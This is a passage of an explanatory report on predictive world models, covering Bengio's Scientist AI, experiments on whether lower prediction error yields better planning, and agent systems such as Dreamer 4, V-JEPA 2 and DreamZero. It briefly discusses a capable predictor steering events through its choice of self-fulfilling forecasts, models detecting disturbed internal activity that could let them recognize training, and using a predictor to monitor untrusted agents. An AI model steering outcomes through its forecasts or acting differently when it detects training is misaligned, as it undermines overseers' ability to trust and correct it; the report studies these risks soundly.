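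Future harm is rarely certain enough for a "true" or "false" answer. Bengio therefore suggests asking whether the posterior probability of harm lies within a given range, such as 90% to 95%. That question has a definite answer, even if nobody has the computing power to find it.

The remaining difficulty is that the Predictor may not use words as people do. Bengio and colleagues expect an altered meaning to lead to errors somewhere, because the same words must also fit paraphrases, measurements, contradictions and claims from many sources. In the hospital example, a later death certificate might expose the wrong meaning. When someone asked Bengio which part of the programme would be hardest, he said he couldn't completely rule out this change in meaning, and suggested designing tests for it.

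### Choosing among self-fulfilling answers

In the bank example, a forecast of a 5% chance of a run and a forecast of 99% would each be accurate if published. The Predictor avoids choosing between them by answering conditional questions, such as how likely a run is if the newspaper publishes 5%. The scaffold then chooses which forecast to publish, using written criteria that people can audit. It would choose 5% if the criteria favored less harm.

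Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to such conditional questions is still an open problem.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues that a capable system could use any choice between self-fulfilling answers to steer events. Heitzig also rejects asking what would happen if nobody learned the answer, because someone who reads the answer is no longer in that situation. Heitzig instead proposes reporting a set of probabilities determined by a fixed rule. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result if people acted on all or part of it, and the system reports the smallest such set.

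To find it, a program starts a list with the chance of the event if the system gives no answer. It then adds the chance that would result from announcing that value, and does the same for every combination of values on the list. Sometimes this process never ends, but Heitzig proves that a version with rounded values always ends.

In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each be self-fulfilling, and her chance without a forecast is 40%. The smallest set contains only values between 10% and 40%, because starting from 40% leads down to 10%, so it leaves out the better possibilities. A version that must include every self-fulfilling value gives a range from 10% to 90%, which is too wide to be much use to the founder.

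Heitzig presents the method as a possible addition to Scientist AI. It removes the system's discretion, but it also stops the scaffold from deliberately choosing the least harmful forecast, such as one that could prevent a run on the bank.

### Tests so far

Fornasiere and colleagues say that work on the system is under way. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed no test of a trained Predictor, but it did list an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The models could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity, including in ways that resemble a common training technique. The researchers discuss whether this ability could help a model recognize that it is being trained.

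*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026), an independent study, tested whether ordinary language models already have the consistency that Scientist AI's training is meant to produce. The study gave seven models problems with a hidden cause, such as whether a news source is careful. Suppose a model gives a report a 70% chance of being true. Asked separately, it gives a 60% chance that the source is careful, a 90% chance that the report is true if the source is careful, and a 50% chance that the report is true if the source isn't. These answers imply that the report has a 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74% chance of being true, which is 4 percentage points above the model's first answer.

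The gap averaged 1.5 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions. Longer reasoning didn't help. DeepSeek was less consistent than GPT-6.1 Sol even though it used about 16,900 units of text per answer, compared with about 400 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

The comparison covered only 95 problems, but it suggests that the best models can be fairly consistent without special training. LawZero will therefore need more than consistent answers to show that its method works better. Potash also found that, in every model, larger gaps tended to go with larger errors, so a scaffold could use the gaps to identify unreliable answers. The study didn't test for hidden goals, and a perfectly consistent model could still be deceptive.

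### A predictor in a market for agents

Gwern's argument that agents will outcompete tools also applies to Scientist AI. Some critics also doubt that it could learn cause and effect from a fixed set of records. Those records can include the results of other people's experiments, so the Predictor can learn from more than correlations, though it can't choose the next experiment.

Bengio and colleagues would let the scaffold search databases, run programs and pass the results to the Predictor. If a learned component chose which tools to use, it would be judged by how much it improved the predictions. They would not train the Predictor on the results of its own interactions with the world, because that would bring back the pressure they want to avoid, so they might have to give up some of the gains that reinforcement learning has brought to current models.

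In April 2026, the podcast host Rob Wiblin asked Bengio how the proposal could help when companies want agents. Bengio answered that, in the short term, the Predictor could serve as a guardrail for agents that people don't fully trust. Companies already monitor their agents, and preventing a harmful action only requires predicting that it will be harmful.

Bengio's longer-term plan is to build an agent from the Predictor. For each possible action, the system would estimate how likely the action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and use these estimates to decide what to do. The user would supply the goal, so the Predictor wouldn't need one of its own. In the transcript published by 80,000 Hours, he says the same kind of mathematics can provide guarantees for such an agent, but the 2026 paper doesn't include a proof of this.

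An agent of this kind would also make the Predictor's unintentional errors more dangerous. Suppose the agent considers 10,000 harmful plans and the Predictor mistakenly rates one in 1,000 as safe. About ten harmful plans would pass the check, and the agent might choose one because it looked especially effective, much as the route planner favoured the missing bridge.

Bengio told Wiblin that Scientist AI might be more capable than current systems and could reuse most of their data and techniques. Wiblin replied that if that were true, companies would be investing more in it. Bengio said companies hadn't yet seen the mathematics, and that competition kept them focused on small improvements to their current methods. Wiblin suggested that a company losing the race might have more reason to try something different.

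A full-scale Scientist AI would cost billions of dollars, far more than LawZero has raised. Bengio acknowledged that it might not arrive in time, but thought the stakes justified trying. Meanwhile, he asked companies not to design the next generation of AI with systems they can't trust.

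## Experiments on whether better prediction gives better planning

Bengio's plan to build an agent from a predictor depends on accurate predictions leading to good choices. Researchers have tested whether they do in simulated worlds and on a few real robots. Typically, they give the same planner several models of one environment and compare each model's prediction error with how well the planner performs using that model.

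### Objective mismatch

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, gave the problem its name. They used two standard simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and making a two-legged "half cheetah" run. They trained 1,000 models of the first and 2,400 of the second. For each model they measured the likelihood it gave to recorded next states, where higher is more accurate, and the average reward a planner earned with it over ten trials. If accuracy settled performance, the correlation between the two would be 1. Lambert and colleagues found much lower values:

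| Data used to measure accuracy | Cart and pole | Half cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Expert runs | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Runs collected during learning | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Points spread over all states | −0.06 | 0.19 |

For the cart, a model's accuracy in the states an expert passes through predicted reward fairly well, but its accuracy averaged over all possible states did not predict reward at all. The half-cheetah results don't follow this pattern.

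Lambert and colleagues also searched for small changes to a good cart model that would lower the planner's reward without lowering the model's likelihood. They changed only the last layer, which held about 1% of the model's parameters. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. Nobody would train a model this way, but the test shows that the planner's reward can fall by nearly half without any drop in the model's accuracy score.

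*Mismatched No More* describes two ways *objective mismatch* can arise. An agent may seek out the few states where a mostly accurate model is wrong, as the route planner did with the missing bridge. Or it may never visit the states where an inaccurate model is wrong, so the errors don't affect its performance.

Lambert and colleagues' remedy was to give errors near the expert's path more weight in training. The planner then needed less data to do well, but the method requires knowing the expert's path in advance. Data from too close to that path made the planner worse, because the planner sometimes strayed to where the model couldn't make useful predictions. Researchers soon proposed many other remedies. Wei, Lambert and colleagues surveyed them in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and still considered the best way to learn a model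 an open question.

### Moving errors without changing their total

Trained models differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell why one plans better than another. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) isolates one factor, the part of the world that a model gets wrong.

Their agent moves around an 8 × 8 grid and has 60 moves to pick up a key, open a door in a wall and reach a goal. Twelve variables describe this world. Six matter: the agent's two coordinates, the key's two coordinates, whether the agent is carrying the key and whether the door is open. The other six are a colour that stays the same for the whole episode, a switch that flips at every step, and the coordinates of two moving objects that never affect anything.

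Wang and colleagues started with the true rules of the grid and added random noise to the predictions. One setting controlled the noise on the six relevant variables, and a second controlled it on the rest. They combined eight levels of the first setting with six of the second to make 48 models. By raising one setting and lowering the other, they could move error between the two groups of variables without changing the total. They added seven neural networks trained on recorded moves, for 55 models in all.

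Every model was paired with the same kind of planner. For the 48 noisy models, the planner tried all 256 sequences of four moves, looked up how good each predicted end state was, made the first move of the best sequence, and then planned again. Total error was the squared error averaged over all 12 variables and ten predicted steps. *Decision-relevant prediction error* was the same average over only the six relevant variables, with each variable weighted by how much it affects the best achievable result.

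Across the 55 models, total error had a rank correlation of −0.25 with the planner's success, and decision-relevant error had one of −0.84. A value of −1 would mean that the model with less error always planned better. Some of the models show why the two measures differ so much:

| Model | Total error | Decision-relevant error | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 0.020 | 0 | 97% |
| Noise on irrelevant variables | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
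| Heavy noise on irrelevant variables | 1.864 | 0 | 97% |
| Noise mainly on relevant variables | 0.152 | 0.23 | 37% |
| Neural network, standard training | 0.145 | 0.076 | 75% |
| Neural network, relevant variables only | 0.102 | 0.011 | 4% |

The second and fourth models have almost the same total error, but one succeeds 97% of the time and the other 37%. The third has about 12 times as much error as the fourth but still plans well.

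Even relevant errors did no harm when they were small enough, because the planner rounded positions to the nearest square. Noise of 0.1 squares per step had no effect, but the success rate fell to 85% at 0.2 squares and to 37% at 0.35.

The experiment's design partly guarantees its result, because the planner uses only the six relevant variables. The figure of −0.25 also depends on which models Wang and colleagues chose to build. Among models with the same noise on the irrelevant variables, those with less total error never plan worse. Total error is misleading only when models differ in where their errors fall, and the experiment can't show how often that happens in models that weren't designed to differ this way.

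### Changing the task

Wang and colleagues then set a second task on the same grid, with two possible goals. The colour determined which goal was real and which was a trap. They compared two models, one with noise on the colour and the other with an equal amount of noise on the flipping switch. The model that was wrong about the colour had slightly less total error, 0.310 against 0.333.

On the original task, the agent succeeded 97% of the time with either model. On the new task, it still succeeded 97% of the time with the model that was wrong about the switch, but only 82% of the time with the other, walking into the trap in 35 of 240 episodes. Wang and colleagues call this a reversal of the ranking, although the models were tied on the original task. No single accuracy score could have identified the better model for both tasks.

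### Finding out which errors matter

Wang and colleagues knew which variables mattered because they had built the world. To test whether a developer could learn this from data, they trained a network to estimate the value of each state and measured how much the estimate changed when they altered one variable at a time. This method put about 40% of the weight on variables that have no effect, and the resulting error measure predicted success no better than total error did.

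A partly wrong list of relevant variables can be almost as bad. Adding just the colour to the six relevant variables weakened the correlation for the 48 noisy models from −0.98 to −0.45. Leaving out some relevant variables did no harm, but only because the noise affected all six in the same way.

Decision-relevant error also failed to predict planning success across the seven neural networks. Both error measures had a correlation of +0.43 with success, so networks with more error tended to plan better, though seven networks are too few to establish a trend. The network trained only on the relevant variables had the lowest decision-relevant error but succeeded 4% of the time, because its predictions drifted into states unlike any in its training data.

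Another network failed because its training data, 12,000 random moves, hardly ever included picking up the key. Its average errors were small on every variable, but it never learned that picking up the key means carrying it, so its planner found no way through the door and never succeeded. Giving extra weight to key and door events in training produced the best of the seven networks, with 79% success, but the developers had to know which events to weight.

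### Models that predict abstract features

A *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA) predicts abstract features of the next image rather than its pixels. The network also learns the features, so it can make prediction trivially easy by giving every image the same ones. Training normally includes a loss term that prevents this. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined a model trained without the term. Its prediction error was about 10,000 times lower than that of a model trained with the term, but it planned worse on every task.

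Healthy models can also improve at prediction without improving at planning. Cheung and He (2026) studied LeWorldModel, a JEPA with 15 million parameters, in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*. To measure prediction error in terms of physical positions, they trained a separate network to read positions from the features of real images, froze it, and applied it to the predicted features. They then trained LeWorldModel for five more passes through its data and tested each saved version with the same planner.

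In a task called PushT, the planner pushes a block to a target position. The first extra training pass cut prediction error by 32% and raised the success rate from 90.0% to 94.4%. Over the next four passes, the error fell by another 11%, but the success rate only reached 94.7%. Across 15 saved versions of the model, one from each of the five passes in three training runs, the correlation between prediction error and success rate was −0.01.

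Success stopped rising even though the task still left room for improvement. When the block started in a place that was rare in the training data, success rose from 80% to 89% after the first pass but was about 88% after the fifth. In TwoRoom, where the agent moves through a doorway, extra training cut the error by 93%, but success fell by 0.7 percentage points, well within the margin of error.

The tests could have missed small gains. Cheung and He estimate that a single test of 50 problems can't detect differences below about 4 to 7 points. On a third task, moving a cube, one unchanged model's success rate varied from 58% to 84% depending on the random seed.

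The amount of training data near the starting position did predict success. On PushT, the original model did 18 points better from common positions than from rare ones. Yet when Cheung and He raised the share of rare positions in the training data from 27% to 44%, planning from those positions didn't detectably improve.

*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of LeWorldModel on TwoRoom. The version with the lowest one-step prediction error was the worst at reaching distant goals. The versions may also have differed in how many past images they used, so the difference in accuracy may not explain the planning result.

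### Errors shared by every option

Part of a model's error may be the same for all the available actions, and that part doesn't change which action a planner chooses. Suppose three pushes would leave a block 10, 12 and 14 cm from its target. A model that predicts 15, 17 and 19 cm has a mean squared error of 25, but a planner using it would still choose the best push. If the model instead predicted 13, 12 and 11 cm, its mean squared error would be only 6, but the planner would choose the worst push.

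Min and colleagues split the prediction errors of four types of model on four tasks into a part shared across actions and a part that differed between actions. They ran 300 sequences of actions in a simulator from the same starting state and compared the results with the predictions. The shared part was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, correcting only the part that differed between actions led to better choices than correcting the shared part, even though it left more total error. In a separate test of LeWorldModel, correcting the shared part worked better on two tasks, so there is no general rule about which part to correct.

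These corrections used the true outcomes, which a planner never has. Min and colleagues also tried to get the same benefit through training, using six objectives and 72 runs. Some objectives reduced the errors in the differences, but none of those they tested with a planner gave a confirmed improvement over ordinary extra training.

### Learning from which plans succeed

A planner has to choose among the few options that its model rates best, where the ratings are least reliable. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared LeWorldModel's predicted distances to the goal with distances calculated from actual outcomes. The rank correlation was 0.90 across all the options but 0.11 among the four that the model rated best. Some drop is inevitable, since the top options have similar predictions and a small error can reorder them, but the planner's choice depends on that order.

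D-JEPA learns directly from the results of plans. During training, a simulator runs many plans from the same starting state and records which succeed. A small network then learns to compare all the plans and adjust their ratings. The adjustments are limited, so the network can reorder plans with similar ratings but not plans whose ratings are far apart. Most of the original predictor stays the same, and only the final choice is trained for success.

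| Test | Original choice | D-JEPA |
|---|---|---|
| PushT (256 starting states) | 83.6% | 87.9% |
| Four simulated two-armed robot tasks | 61.7% | 76.8% |
| Two tasks on a physical robot arm | 64% | 81% |

The PushT test compared D-JEPA with LeWorldModel on starting states that Liu and colleagues selected because the choice was close. A weighted average of four existing models' rankings scored 85.9% on those states, so D-JEPA's advantage over this simpler method was five starting states out of 256. The gains on robots are larger, but the physical test had only 100 pairs of trials. D-JEPA also needs a record of successes and failures from each new task.

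### Video generators in closed loop

*Closed-loop evaluation* tests a world model by letting an agent act on its predictions and scoring the results. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this with video generators in *World-In-World*. An agent proposes several plans, and the generator produces a video of what the agent would see under each. Another component picks the most promising plan. The agent carries out some or all of it in a simulated building or with a simulated robot arm, looks at the result and plans again.

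Adding a generator raised the agent's success at identifying partly hidden objects from 50.3% to as much as 64.8%. Success at finding the spot where a photograph was taken rose from 35.4% to 46.5%. Success with the robot arm rose only from 44.5% to 46.5%, probably because contact between objects is hard to predict, but with a weaker arm controller it rose from 24.0% to 44.7%.

The generators with the best-looking videos were not reliably the most useful. Success at identifying objects correlated more closely with *controllability* than with visual quality. Controllability is a kind of accuracy, which Zhang and colleagues measured as the similarity between the predicted view and the view the agent would really get after its action. World-In-World is therefore evidence for judging a world model by how well it predicts the effects of actions rather than by how realistic it looks.

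Training a generator on actions and the views they produce helped more than starting with a larger one. With this training, a generator with 1.5 billion parameters reached 61.0% success on hidden objects, while one with 14 billion reached 59.5% without it. Zhang and colleagues also improved results without changing the generator. Simulating about 11 futures per episode instead of 3 raised success on hidden objects from 53.4% to 61.0%. In the photograph task, success rose from 43.1% to 47.9% when they chose the plan whose predicted view looked most like the photograph instead of asking a vision-language model to choose.

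### When accuracy and performance rise together

Perfect predictions would have helped in many of these experiments. Min and colleagues replaced LeWorldModel's predictions with the features of what really happened, then measured the rank correlation between the planner's ratings and the true physical results. The correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.63 on PushT, and from 0.46 to 0.98 on a task where a jointed arm reaches for a target. It stayed near zero on the cube task. The distance between features was a poor measure of progress towards the goal in that task, so better predictions could not have fixed the planner's choices.

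More faithful models also give better estimates of how well robot controllers perform, without running them in the real world. *ProWorld* (2026) describes a video model whose estimated success rates for 12 combinations of controller and task had a correlation of 0.95 with the real rates, compared with 0.33 and 0.67 for two other models. In *Beckmann World Models* (2026), the proposed model estimated controller scores on PushT with an average error of 0.010, compared with 0.031 and 0.020 for two versions of a rival. It also gave the best planning result, but by a less clear margin.

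Some of the mismatch may come from measuring accuracy one step ahead when planners look many steps ahead. In *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning*, Brunzema, Hose and Trimpe (2026) regard accurate long-range prediction as necessary for decisions based on a model. They trained models on whole sequences instead of single steps and got better long-range predictions across a range of simulated systems and on data from a real unstable robot.

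The experiments suggest that accuracy is good for telling a poor model from a decent one but bad for choosing between decent ones. Cheung and He's PushT results fit this well. The correlation between error and success is −0.88 if the original model is included, almost entirely because of the first extra pass.

Accuracy is also the better target when the task may change. A value-equivalent model of the grid could have left out the colour, and a developer would have had to retrain it for the second task. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) notes that fitting a model closely to one task is often acceptable but becomes a serious problem when the environment changes.

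### Proposals for better tests

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, argue that developers often claim more for a world model than their tests can support. They arrange tests in eight levels, from whether a video looks plausible to whether training inside the model produces a better policy. They say a developer who claims a model is useful for planning should test it at the planning level. They also want developers to try different actions from the same starting point, and to measure how strongly a planner favors actions whose results the model overrates. They accept video quality as a measure for models that only make videos.

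*WorldFailBench* (2026) tests whether world models reproduce a robot controller's failures. It runs the same controller from the same start in a world model and in a reference environment, and checks whether the controller fails in the same way and at the same stage in both. A world model that shows the controller succeeding where it would really fail would be dangerous for testing robots, even if the model's predictions were good on average.

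Closed-loop tests require a lot of resources, so a less demanding substitute would be valuable. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) proposes a measure called the plannable range, which developers can calculate without running the planner. For seven of eight new tasks, it correctly predicted whether planning would succeed.

According to the survey *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026), no benchmark it covers tests a robot that predicts before acting against a matched robot that acts directly, with separate results for each ability. World-In-World compares agents with and without a world model, but those with one also use more computing power for each decision.

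### From small worlds to large models

Wang and colleagues' grid has 12 variables, and Cheung and He's model is thousands of times smaller than a large language model. A small network has to trade accuracy on one thing for accuracy on another, so its training objective matters a great deal. A much larger network might improve at everything at once, and total error would then rank models correctly. But a large general model also has far more irrelevant detail to learn, and rare events like picking up the key could still have little effect on its average error. None of these experiments varies size widely enough, with everything else held fixed, to tell which effect is stronger.

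The small worlds also make the problem easier in one respect, because each has a known goal. Researchers can reset a simulator to the same state, try every option and record which ones succeed. Users of a general model have many different goals, often without a clear test of success, so nobody can list all the errors that matter. Success in these experiments means reaching a goal the researchers set, so the results are evidence about performing tasks, not about helping people or being safe.

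## Systems built by adding goals and actions to a predictive model

Engineers have turned predictive models into working agents by adding goals and a way to act. Each system shows that this approach can work, but not how often it would work in other cases. The systems differ in what the model learns to predict, where its goals come from, and how much data about actions it needs.

### MuZero

DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero (2019) learns to predict only what it needs for planning. One neural network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers. A second takes that list and a possible move, and predicts the next list and any reward. A third estimates how well the game is going and which moves are worth considering. MuZero uses these networks to search through sequences of possible moves before it makes a move.

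MuZero isn't trained to reconstruct the board, so its internal representation can leave out anything that doesn't affect the score. According to the survey *World Models*, MuZero reached superhuman performance in several domains without being given the rules.

MuZero learned entirely from its own play, and the game's score shaped everything it learned. Like other models tailored to one goal, it might need retraining for a new one, such as keeping as many pawns as possible in chess instead of winning.

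### Dreamer

The Dreamer programs learn to predict their observations and rewards, then practise inside the resulting model. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes the third version, the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch without human data. Players must gather materials and make a series of tools before they can mine a diamond. Every copy found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play at 20 steps per second. In a separate test, the researchers stopped either the rewards or the reconstruction of observations from shaping the program's internal features, and found that Dreamer relied mostly on reconstruction.

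Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, introduced Dreamer 4, which learned to find diamonds without ever practising in the real game. Its training had three stages:

1. A world model learned to predict video from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, which included the players' mouse and keyboard actions.
2. The researchers added small networks that choose actions and predict rewards. The first learned to imitate the players, and the second learned from records of events in the game.
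3. The action network practised by reinforcement learning on sequences that the world model imagined, while the world model stayed fixed.

In 1,000 hour-long test episodes, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and found a diamond 0.7% of the time. Experienced human players take about 20 minutes to find a diamond. A rival agent that also imitated human players, but started from Gemma 3, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. Gemma 3 had learned from far more images and text, but imitation worked better with the world model's features, so learning to predict video helped even before the agent practised in imagination.

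People supplied the goals and much of the plan. Hafner and colleagues defined 20 tasks and, in the tests, gave the agent a fixed sequence of tasks leading to diamonds.

They also kept the goal from distorting the predictions. The part of the network that predicts the world doesn't receive the agent's task as input, so the task can affect its predictions only through the agent's actions. Otherwise it might predict a diamond simply because the agent was looking for one. They trained the world model without the extra recordings of successful play that the action network imitated, because these would have made its predictions too optimistic.

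A person tried to complete 16 tasks inside Dreamer 4's simulation of Minecraft and succeeded at 14, compared with 5 in a rival model called Oasis. When the player placed a few blocks in Oasis, the model soon added large structures that the player hadn't built. This is useless to a planner that has to predict the effect of placing one more block, though it may be a realistic prediction, since people who place a few blocks often keep building.

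Hafner and colleagues also trained the world model on all the video while hiding most of the action records. With actions for only 100 hours, the model got 85% of the gain in pixel accuracy that the full set of actions provides, and with 10 hours it got 53%. It could also predict the effects of actions in two parts of the game that it had seen only in video without action records. But this test measured only prediction. The agent that found diamonds had action records for all 2,541 hours, so the test doesn't show that 100 hours would have been enough for it to find them.

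### V-JEPA 2

A system that can learn mostly from ordinary video has far more data available than one that needs video with recorded actions. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a network at Meta on over 1 million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each video, and the network learned to predict abstract features of the missing parts. This taught it how scenes usually change, but not how a robot's movements would change them, because the videos included no record of actions.

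The researchers then froze this network and trained a second one on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings, or about one hour for every 16,000 hours of video used to train the first. The second network learned to predict the features of the next image from the current image, the arm's position and its next movement. The recordings included failures and had no labels for the task, the reward or whether the attempt succeeded.

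The user gives the robot a photograph of the goal. A planner tries many sequences of movements in the model and picks the one whose predicted features are closest to those of the photograph. The robot makes the first movement, takes a new image and plans again. The researchers limited each movement to about 13 cm, because larger ones were rare in the training data and their predictions would have been less reliable.

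Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2 on robot arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in its training data. In the three reaching tests they plotted, it moved the arm to within 4 cm of the target. They also compared it with Octo, which had learned to imitate more than a million robot recordings, and Cosmos, a video generator trained on 20 million hours of video. Both were trained further on the dataset that supplied V-JEPA 2's robot recordings. V-JEPA 2 had the highest success rate on tasks such as grasping a cup and moving a box, with ten trials per task. The comparison favours predicting features over generating video, but Assran and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, so there may be a better way to use it.

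V-JEPA 2 also needed help with longer tasks, such as picking up an object and placing it elsewhere. The researchers gave it three photographs, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in its final position, and fixed how many steps it spent on each. A photograph can't express every goal. For example, a picture of a full glass on a table doesn't show whether the robot may spill water and refill the glass on the way.

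### Predicting video and actions together

Engineers have usually trained a robot's world model and its policy separately. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) explains that with separate training, the world model's prediction errors never adjust the policy. A *world action model* combines the two by learning to predict both future images and the robot's actions.

In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA describe DreamZero, a robot control system they built from a video generator. The generator had learned from web video, and they trained it further on about 500 hours of recordings of people remotely operating a two-armed robot in homes, shops and other places. Given an instruction and the robot's camera view, DreamZero generates a short video of what should happen next and the actions to match. After the robot acts, DreamZero replaces the predicted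 images with real ones, which stops errors from building up.

Generating video is slow. At first DreamZero took 5.7 seconds to compute 1.6 seconds of movement, but the team later reduced the computing time to 0.15 seconds.

They compared DreamZero with policies that learn actions without predicting video. The scores give partial credit for unfinished tasks:

| Test on the two-armed robot | DreamZero | Best policy without video prediction |
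|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks with new objects and places | 62.2% | 27.4% |
| New tasks, such as untying shoelaces | 39.5% | 16.3% |

The rival policies had trained on thousands of hours of data from other robots. Without that training, they made almost no progress. On a different robot arm, DreamZero fully completed 22.5% of new tasks, compared with 12.5% and 7.5% for its two rivals, so all the systems were unreliable at new tasks. When Ye and colleagues trained the systems further on three tasks, DreamZero was clearly better at only one.

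These results don't isolate the benefit of predicting video, because DreamZero started from a network trained on video, while the systems it was compared with started from networks trained on still images and text. A fairer test would be to train the same video network on the same robot data, with and without the video-prediction objective. *Physical AI* (2026) cites Fast-WAM as evidence that training on video can help even if the finished robot doesn't generate any. Much of the benefit may therefore come from what the network learns during training rather than from predicting the future before each action.

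DreamZero can also learn from video that has no action records. Training on 12 minutes of video of people or 20 minutes of another robot raised its score for progress on new tasks by more than 42% relative to what it was before.

DreamZero has no separate reward function. Its recordings show people deliberately using robots to do useful things, so when someone asks it to fold a shirt, it predicts a video of the robot folding the shirt. If the operators had folded shirts carelessly, a more accurate model would have predicted careless folding and carried it out. Ye and colleagues found that most failures came from errors in the predicted video, which the robot then copied.

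Training one network both to generate detailed images and to predict precise actions can also cause problems. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) warns that these two objectives may sometimes conflict. A small error in the position of a robot's gripper hardly affects an image's average accuracy but can make the robot miss a cup.

### LeCun's architecture

LeCun wants to keep goals in a separate part of the system. He decided to leave Meta in November 2025 (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). His new company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to develop world models (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

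LeCun first set out the design in a 2022 paper and presented it again in his April 2026 lecture slides, *World Models*. A perception network estimates the current state of the world, and a world model predicts how a sequence of actions would change it. A separate cost module has two parts. The task cost measures how far the final state is from the goal, and guardrail costs penalize unsafe states along the way. If s₁ to s_T are the predicted states, the planner looks for the actions that minimise

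C_task(s_T) + Σ C_guard(s_t)

For long tasks, LeCun proposes a hierarchy of world models. For a trip from his New York office to Paris, the high-level plan would include getting to the airport. That would become the goal of a lower-level plan, which would include going down to the street and finding a taxi. Higher-level models leave out details, which allows them to predict further ahead.

Developers can inspect or replace these objectives without changing the world model, but a guardrail can only depend on what the model represents. If the model doesn't represent how full a cup is, a guardrail against spilling coffee won't work, however carefully someone writes it.

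People use the term "world model" for very different things. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes one startup that builds video-game worlds, while LeCun uses the term for something that lets an agent predict the consequences of its own actions. In his slides, he says a world model should predict these consequences in an abstract description of the world, and should not be a simulator, a digital twin or a video generator. A system controlling a car needs to predict where nearby vehicles will go, but a video generator also has to draw every leaf on the trees.

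DreamZero controls robots by generating video, which contradicts the strongest version of this view. V-JEPA 2's results compared with Cosmos support the weaker claim that a system can plan well without generating video.

### What a world model should simulate

In *Critiques of World Models*, Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025) argue that a world model should simulate "all actionable possibilities of the real world", so that an agent can try out plans in thought before choosing one. They agree with LeCun that a world model's purpose isn't to make videos. A video generator that produces a single fixed future doesn't meet their standard, because it can't show the agent what would happen if the agent acted differently.

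They also want a world model to cover people's thoughts, feelings and social behaviour. In their example, a man sees someone crying and decides whether to help by imagining what might happen, which he couldn't do with a model of physical motion alone. She might stop crying, she might keep crying but feel grateful, or he might exhaust himself.

This is one reason Xing and colleagues object to LeCun's emphasis on sensory data. LeCun calculates that a four-year-old has taken in about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, slightly more than the 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes of text used to train a typical large language model. Xing and colleagues argue that much of what a camera records is repetitive, while text condenses human experience and describes things no camera can see, such as regret or justice. They would train models on both text and sensory data.

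Their main technical objection is that a JEPA's encoder, which turns images into features, can reduce the training error to zero by giving every image the same features. They think the usual safeguards against this are poorly understood. They would add a decoder that turns the predicted features back into an image, then compare that image with the real one. A model that gave every image the same features would then have a large error.

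They also prove that, if the encoder and decoder nearly undo each other, the error in features is at most the error in images plus a small amount. But a small error in features doesn't guarantee a small error in images. If a model's features leave out the colour of a traffic light, it could predict the features perfectly and still miss the light changing from green to red. Only a comparison with the real image would reveal the mistake.

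LeCun considers it an advantage that a model can leave things out, because much of an image is unpredictable or irrelevant. But the colour in Wang and colleagues' grid was irrelevant to one task and decisive in the next. Comparing predictions with images protects against leaving out something important, though it also makes the model use capacity on details that no task will need.

Xing and colleagues also disagree with LeCun about how to use the finished model. LeCun recommends searching for a plan before each action and using reinforcement learning only when plans don't produce the predicted results. Xing and colleagues reply that such searches are slow and usually look no more than 20 steps ahead. They would train a policy inside the model in advance, as Dreamer 4 did. Finding a diamond in Minecraft takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, which supports their argument, although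 people divided the task into stages for Dreamer 4. LeCun intends his hierarchy to make long searches manageable, but people still chose V-JEPA 2's intermediate goals.

### Where the goals and actions came from

Prediction supplied most of the learning in the later systems, but none of them got its goals from accuracy alone:

| System | Main source of predictive learning | Data about actions | Source of goals |
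|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Its own play | All of its own play | The game's score |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 hours of recorded play | Mouse and keyboard records for the same hours | Event records and a list of tasks |
| V-JEPA 2 | Over 1 million hours of video | Under 62 hours of robot recordings | Photographs |
| DreamZero | Web video | About 500 hours of robot recordings | Instructions and human demonstrations |

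V-JEPA 2 is the strongest evidence here for starting with prediction, because it needed only 62 hours of robot recordings and no rewards. But its tasks were simple, and these cases don't show how the need for action data grows as tasks get harder. A robot that cooks or cares for a patient would have to predict many kinds of physical contact that are rare in 62 hours of recordings.

Published systems are also a selected sample, so counting only the published successes would overestimate how often adding goals and actions to a predictive model produces a useful agent. Researchers seldom write papers about robots that never worked, and they usually choose the tasks and competing systems for their own tests. LeCun gave a rare account of failure in *AI for the Real World*, where he told Gamble that he had worked on learning from video for over 15 years and spent the first 10 "essentially failing"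 because he was trying to predict pixels.

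## Experiments on language models, from text prediction to action

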